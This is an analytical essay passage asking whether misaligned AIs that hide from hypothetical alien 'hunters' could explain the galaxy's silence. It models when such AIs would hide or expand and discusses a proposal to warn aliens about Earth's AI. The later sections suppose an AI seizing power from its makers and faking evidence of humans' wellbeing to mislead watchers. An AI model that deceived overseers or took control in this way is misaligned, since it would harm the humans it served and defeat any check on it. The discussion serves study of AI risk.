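Suppose an AI launches its first colony ships 200 years after its makers began using radio. A hunter must be within 100 light-years to strike before the launch, even with a weapon that travels at nearly the speed of light. At that distance, the radio signal takes 100 years to reach the hunter and the weapon takes another 100 years to arrive. Covering every star in our galaxy would take at least two million hunting stations with that range. If weapons travel at a tenth of the speed of light, each station can cover only the space within about 18 light-years, and the number rises to about 300 million.

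The stations must also be in place before the first expander appears in each region. If the hunters leave a single gap, an expander that arises there can grow for thousands of years before anyone reaches it, and by then it may control far more resources than they do. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, simulated civilizations spreading among 200 planets and found that even the dominant ones left large gaps in which small civilizations survived. Their toy model, in which planets eventually run out of attempts to colonize, is weak evidence about real hunters, but it illustrates how a civilization can dominate a galaxy without being present everywhere in it.

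Hunters could hardly cover the galaxy from home unless nearly every civilization were a hunter and the oldest one in each area had become one, but they could spread quietly, like the probes in Lane's surveillance network. The number of stations is not a serious obstacle for machines that copy themselves, since a little over three further doublings would turn the roughly 200,000 probes Lane needs into two million.

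But a network like this would no longer look much like Liu's forest. If several rivals each had a station near every star, they would keep running into one another and probably could not all stay hidden. One power would more likely dominate. Kent also considers this possibility, in which a single stealthy predator shares the galaxy with species too inconspicuous for it to find. Silence would then depend on how reliable one network was, rather than on thousands of separate decisions to hide. With 1,000 would-be expanders, the network would have to stop about 99.93 per cent of them to give even odds of silence.

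Such a network would have known about life on Earth for a very long time, so it must be waiting for signs of technology before attacking. If the nearest station is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 light-years, it has a one in eight chance of being within 50, close enough to have detected our radio signals and hit us by now. Our survival so far therefore lowers the probability that such a network exists only slightly, from 0.069 to about 0.061.

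### Whether hiding answers the visibility objection

Fear of hidden rivals gives some AIs a good reason not to expand visibly. This answers the visibility objection for any one AI, and perhaps for a few. If our galaxy has produced just three such AIs, each needs only a 79 per cent chance of hiding for there to be an even chance that all three are hidden.

But if there have been only three, something else already accounts for most of the filtering. An AI that hides 99 times in 100 explains only one of the roughly eleven hard steps Hanson counted, which leaves ten unexplained.

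Fear of hidden rivals also gives an AI's makers a reason to hide if they stay in charge. If fear keeps both the makers and their AIs out of sight, the sky looks the same whether or not the AIs take over, and the filter is fear, not misaligned AI. AI would make a difference only if it hid better than its makers. It might, since a single AI has no rival factions that could reveal its presence.

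## Whether an AI that hides would go on hiding

An AI might hide only at first, because it can expand openly later but can't undo being seen. How long it hides depends partly on what it can learn while it waits and partly on whether someone else expands first.

Suppose an AI is perfectly safe at home, and expanding openly would have a 50 per cent chance of killing it if hidden rivals exist and no chance if they don't. Given the galaxy's silence, the probability that hidden rivals exist is 0.069, or 0.0007 if Earth's long survival also counts as evidence against them. Expanding openly would therefore add about a 3.4 per cent risk of death on the first estimate, and under 0.04 per cent on the second.

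A satiable AI that gains only 1 per cent from expanding will accept an added risk of just under one percentage point, so it hides at the higher figure and expands at the lower one. A proportional AI expands at both, and would expand even if it were sure that hunters existed, because it would accept a 50 per cent chance of losing its home system for a 50 per cent chance of gaining the galaxy. A survival-seeker may hide at both, unless scattering copies of itself makes it safer.

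More generally, let *g* be the value of successful expansion, where home is worth 1, and let *d* be the chance that hunters, if they exist, destroy an AI that expands openly. Hiding is better when the probability that hunters exist is above (1 − 1/*g*)/*d*. The table uses *d* = 0.5.

| Value of expanding, compared with home | The AI hides if the probability of hunters is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1% more | 0.2% |
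| 1% more | 2% |
| 10% more | 18% |
| Twice as much, or more | Never hides |

Evidence about hunters therefore matters most to AIs that have little use for the stars. Whether the AI in the second row would go on hiding depends entirely on whether Earth's survival counts as evidence about hunters.

### A danger that never reaches zero

Dam assumes that an AI can never be certain it has found everybody, so searching can never reduce the probability of hunters to zero. This might seem to imply that a careful AI should hide forever.

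It doesn't follow that the AI would go on hiding, because Dam's premise allows the probability to become extremely small. For the AI that gains 1 per cent, the probability only has to fall from 6.9 per cent to below 2 per cent, which would take two rounds of evidence if each halved it. The remaining uncertainty would then be too small to keep the AI at home.

The survival-seeker is the exception, because no gain can make up for even a slight increase in its risk of death. But it still has to weigh the risk of expanding against the risk of staying put. Suppose a stellar explosion or a fault in its own software had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying everything it had at home, and distant copies would remove that danger. It should then accept the 0.04 per cent risk from hunters but refuse the 3.4 per cent one.

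The case for hiding forever resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with far more than it holds. Pascal finds larger promises harder to believe, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minuscule chance of getting it seems worth the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier blog post, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, points out that a very short formula can describe an enormous number. In one notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, while 3^^^3, just one character longer, is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. If a promise loses credibility only as its description gets longer, the reward can grow much faster than the credibility shrinks.

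The argument that extinction is so terrible that any chance of a hunter justifies hiding resembles Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, the mugger can raise his offer whenever Pascal's belief in him falls. But the value of an AI's home system doesn't grow as hunters become less likely, so for most AIs the danger eventually stops mattering.

The proportional AI is more like Pascal, because it would give up a safe home for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tenth of the galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be "reckless", "timid" or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends risking very large gains at very long odds for something even larger. A timid one recommends passing up gains of any size to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive one can rank A above B and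 B above C without ranking A above C. The proportional AI is reckless and the survival-seeker is timid, and neither has made a mistake that more careful reasoning would correct.

Hiding could also be dangerous. Some unseen power might distrust secrecy and destroy whoever hides, or protect only the civilizations it can see. An AI that wants to survive can't count far-fetched dangers of expansion while ignoring equally far-fetched dangers of hiding.

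### Finding hunters before they find you

The better an AI hides, the less it learns from surviving about whether hunters exist. With the earlier figures, a hidden AI has a 10 per cent chance of being found and a 71 per cent chance of dying if it is, so it would survive about 93 per cent of the time even if hunters existed. Surviving therefore lowers its estimate of the probability that hunters exist only from 6.9 to 6.4 per cent.

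An AI that hides could learn from what happens to others, as civilizations do in Ou's reasoning simulation in *Dark Forest Theory*. The established civilizations that hid had seen strikes, and their median estimate was that 13 per cent of the civilizations they found would be destroyed. Those that kept broadcasting still had their starting estimate of 0.5 per cent. When Ou held every estimate at that level, all the civilizations broadcast. But an AI in a galaxy that looks empty has found no others to watch, so this kind of learning would never reduce a strong initial fear of hunters.

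Large telescopes are the safest way to look for more evidence, since they reveal nothing except a little heat. They might pick up the flash of a weapon's launch or the sudden end of another civilization's technosignatures, but they would probably not detect a cold, dormant hunting station. If a noisy young civilization appears nearby only once in a million years, an AI might have to watch for about that long before it saw a hunter act.

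A decoy could speed this up. The AI would put a transmitter far from home, make it sound like a young civilization and see whether anyone destroyed it. A probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to carry the transmitter 100 light-years. If a hunter were another 100 light-years from the decoy, the signal would take a century to reach it, a weapon at nearly the speed of light would take about another century to arrive, and the flash of the impact could take a century more to reach the AI. If something hit the decoy 60 years after it began transmitting, the AI would also learn that the attacker had been within 30 light-years of the decoy.

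A decoy that survives is harder to interpret, because hunters may suspect bait, or may ignore radio and react only to expansion. If there is an even chance that hunters would recognise every decoy the AI could build, then a thousand surviving decoys would lower the probability that hunters exist only to 3.6 per cent, and the AI that gains 1 per cent would stay hidden. The most convincing decoy would be a separate AI that really did expand, but if it survived, it would own the stars it had taken and might not want to share them.

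An AI in hiding could send silent scouts to look for the hunters. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy. A square kilometre of solar collector at the Earth's distance from the Sun receives that much in about nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years, and the last reports would arrive about 20,000 years after the first launch. Scouts could examine cold machinery up close, but they would miss a station drifting between the stars. A hunter that caught a scout might work out where it came from.

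The Solar System is the easiest place to search. The same paper argues that if an old civilization had ever spread through our part of the galaxy, even quietly, its machines should be in or near the Solar System, so their absence is evidence that none did. But nobody has searched the asteroids closely enough to notice a 10-kilogram machine, so such machines could still be there. An AI that controlled the Solar System could search that closely without sending anything to another star.

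The next table starts from a 6.9 per cent probability of hunters and shows how that probability changes if nothing is found. The chances in the middle column are invented, except for the 7 per cent in the first row.

| Evidence | Chance that it would reveal hunters if they exist | Probability of hunters if it reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving in hiding | 7% | 6.4% |
| Watching with telescopes | 10% | 6.3% |
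| Placing decoys | 50% | 3.6% |
| Sending scouts to nearby stars | 80% | 1.5% |

Only the scouts get the probability below 2 per cent, but an AI that gains little from expanding may not think them worth sending. Even completely safe scouts would be worth only a quarter of 1 per cent of its home system, because it would use their findings only to decide whether to collect a 1 per cent gain. If hunters had more than about a 4 per cent chance of tracing the scouts and destroying their sender, the AI would do better not to send them. It could then stay hidden indefinitely because it has so little to gain from expanding, even without an extreme fear of death.

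A proportional AI has much stronger reasons to look. If it could settle ten billion systems, a 3.4 per cent risk would mean an expected loss of about 340 million of them. Waiting 20,000 years for the scouts would lose it only two millionths of the stars' remaining light, equivalent to 20,000 systems. It would probably hide at first and expand later, unless it feared that a rival would settle the systems first.

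### The advantage of going first

If every civilization hides, one that stops hiding can take the stars for itself. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) proposes that the first life to travel between the stars removes all its competitors. It may do this unintentionally, as a construction crew destroys an anthill on a building site. The paper compares the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource takes too much because others will take whatever is left. If a single civilization can take everything, restraint by nearly all the others doesn't prevent it.

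An AI could plan to wait and expand only when it sees a rival doing so. Suppose the rival's expansion is visible from the beginning, and the AI starts expanding the moment the first light from it arrives. If both spread at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, they meet after the AI has covered (1 − *v*)/2 of the original distance between them.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of the speed of light | Share of the distance left for the AI that waited |
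|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The faster an AI can expand, the more it loses by waiting for somebody else to move. At a tenth of the speed of light it loses little, and a galaxy of watchful, patient AIs could remain quiet for a very long time, since each would know that the others could respond. At nine-tenths, it loses almost everything by waiting. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) similarly finds that, among civilizations in different galaxies, the first mover's advantage becomes overwhelming if they can expand faster than about three-quarters of the speed of light. At such speeds, an observer who detected two expanding civilizations would probably end up trapped between them.

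An AI that hides first and expands later may be unable to take territory that others have already claimed. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, civilizations stop expanding where they meet, so each keeps the territory it reached first.

The plan also assumes that the rival is visible from the start. A rival could first spread quietly through millions of star systems and then start using them all at full power. To guard against that, the AI would need to place equipment in other systems too. Each AI would then have a reason to spread quietly because the others might be doing so, even if they would all prefer to stay at home.

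### Whether hunters could stop it from home

Fear of hunters could remove the temptation to expand first if hunters reliably destroyed anyone who tried. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested something like this in reply to Frank Tipler, who argued in 1981 that extraterrestrial life does not exist. According to the 2018 paper, they thought any intelligent species would see the danger of uncontrolled growth, restrain itself and try to destroy any that didn't.

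Distance makes this very difficult for a hunter that stays at home. Suppose an AI expands at a tenth of the speed of light among stars as common as those near the Sun, and a hunter is 100 light-years away. The first light from the expansion reaches the hunter after a century, when the AI has already reached about ten systems. If the hunter fires at once and its weapons travel at nearly the speed of light, they arrive about a century later. By then the AI has reached about 80 systems, because the radius of its region has doubled and the volume has grown eightfold.

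The hunter could aim at all 80 stars in advance. But if each weapon had a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, at least one settlement would still survive 98 times in 100, and it would know that somebody had attacked.

To catch any such AI before it had more than one or two colonies, hunters would need a station within about 20 light-years of every star, which would take more than 200 million stations. Hunters that reacted to the first radio signals would need far fewer stations, but they would have to attack many civilizations that might never have expanded.

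A civilization with 200 million stations has already expanded, however quietly, and it is hard to see why it would leave the stars unused. Hanson raises a version of this problem in *On Berserkers*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He complains that Kent offers pieces of a strategy but never shows that they form a stable whole. He also quotes Kent's own doubts about why a predator that defeated another predator's attempt to dominate the galaxy would not go on to dominate it, and whether a powerful civilization that stayed at home could really have stopped a rival with such ambitions.

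Part of the answer may be that the winner wanted safety, not territory. A satiable AI or a survival-seeker might keep a quiet network of stations and use very little power at each. Hanson thinks inhabited planets would interest others mainly as possible competitors for everything else, which gives such an AI a reason to watch the planets even if it doesn't want them. But the network would have to be in place before the first ambitious expander appeared, so this explanation depends heavily on whether the galaxy's first spacefaring AI happened to be cautious.

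Even hunters that spread and copy themselves might not wipe out their prey. Fourmilab's *CONTEXT* (2021) reproduces a remark in which Hanson quotes a paper on self-copying probes that prey on other probes. The paper found that "significant quantities of prey probes can persist throughout the Galaxy" and concluded that such predators do not solve the Fermi paradox. A proportional AI would accept heavy losses as long as enough of its probes survived.

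### A proposal to make an AI worry about watchers

In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, James_Miller and avturchin (2025) suggest that humans could use an AI's uncertainty about aliens to protect themselves. They want to broadcast a warning that Earth may soon create a misaligned superintelligence, and to advise listeners never to run or build anything described in a message from Earth. They think such an AI would spread fastest by radio. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* describes the danger of a transmission containing the design of an AI that could copy itself once somebody built it.

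The warning is also meant to influence the AI. If listeners know not to trust Earth, the AI can't spread as quickly, so it has less to gain from seizing power. The message would ask listeners to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well. The AI would also have to wait for a reply before it could conclude that nobody was there. A reply from the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, would take five million years. Even then, silence would prove little if civilizations were staying quiet to keep dangerous AIs unsure whether anyone is there, a "reverse dark forest" that James_Miller and avturchin hope for.

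The request that an AI treat its makers well is the most promising part of the message, because the AI could comply by sparing one planet, whereas hiding from hunters would mean giving up the galaxy. A proportional AI that hoped for ten billion systems could leave its makers their whole home system if doing so raised its chance of success by even one in ten billion. So a danger too unlikely to keep such an AI at home might still lead it to spare us.

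But the watchers would need to know how the AI had behaved, and it could send out false evidence of happy humans. It could also take over at once, keep a few people alive in case anyone asked, and decide later what to do with the rest. The broadcast may add little anyway, since a superintelligence could work out for itself that somebody might be watching.

Commenters on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* raised more practical objections. One was that a civilization would benefit from the warning only in the few centuries between inventing radio and either destroying itself or becoming wiser, so the chance of helping anyone was close to zero. The reply was that the possible benefit is enormous and a broadcast is cheap. That may be true, but the argument has the same form as Pascal's mugging, in which a huge possible payoff is used to justify acting on a tiny probability.

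Others doubted that anyone could receive the message, and asked whether even a twin of our civilization at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, could do so. It probably could. The radar at Arecibo, which collapsed in 2020, was as bright within its narrow beam as a 20-trillion-watt transmitter radiating in every direction. By a rough calculation, a dish less than a metre across at Proxima Centauri could receive one bit per second from a radar that strong. Receiving it at the same rate in Andromeda would take about 100,000 square kilometres of antenna, roughly the area of Iceland, pointed at us at the right time.

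It is less clear whether the recipients could understand the message. The proposal mentions CosmicOS, an artificial language intended for anyone who knows physics and computing. A commenter asked whether anybody had tested it on physicists who had never seen it, and nobody in the discussion knew of such a test. Another participant thought simple pictures, encoded like an old television signal, would be a better start.

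The most serious objection is that the warning might provoke an attack. James_Miller and avturchin reply that anyone able to harm us must already know that Earth has life, and that we will have a superintelligence to defend us before an attack could arrive. But hunters may ignore life and attack only when they detect technology. The warning would reveal that we have technology and that something far more dangerous is coming, which would give them a strong reason to strike first. The superintelligence that is supposed to defend us might also be the misaligned AI that the message warns about.

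One commenter thought the warning might make the AI hurry. That seems right, because even a cautious AI has less reason to stay home once others know where it is.
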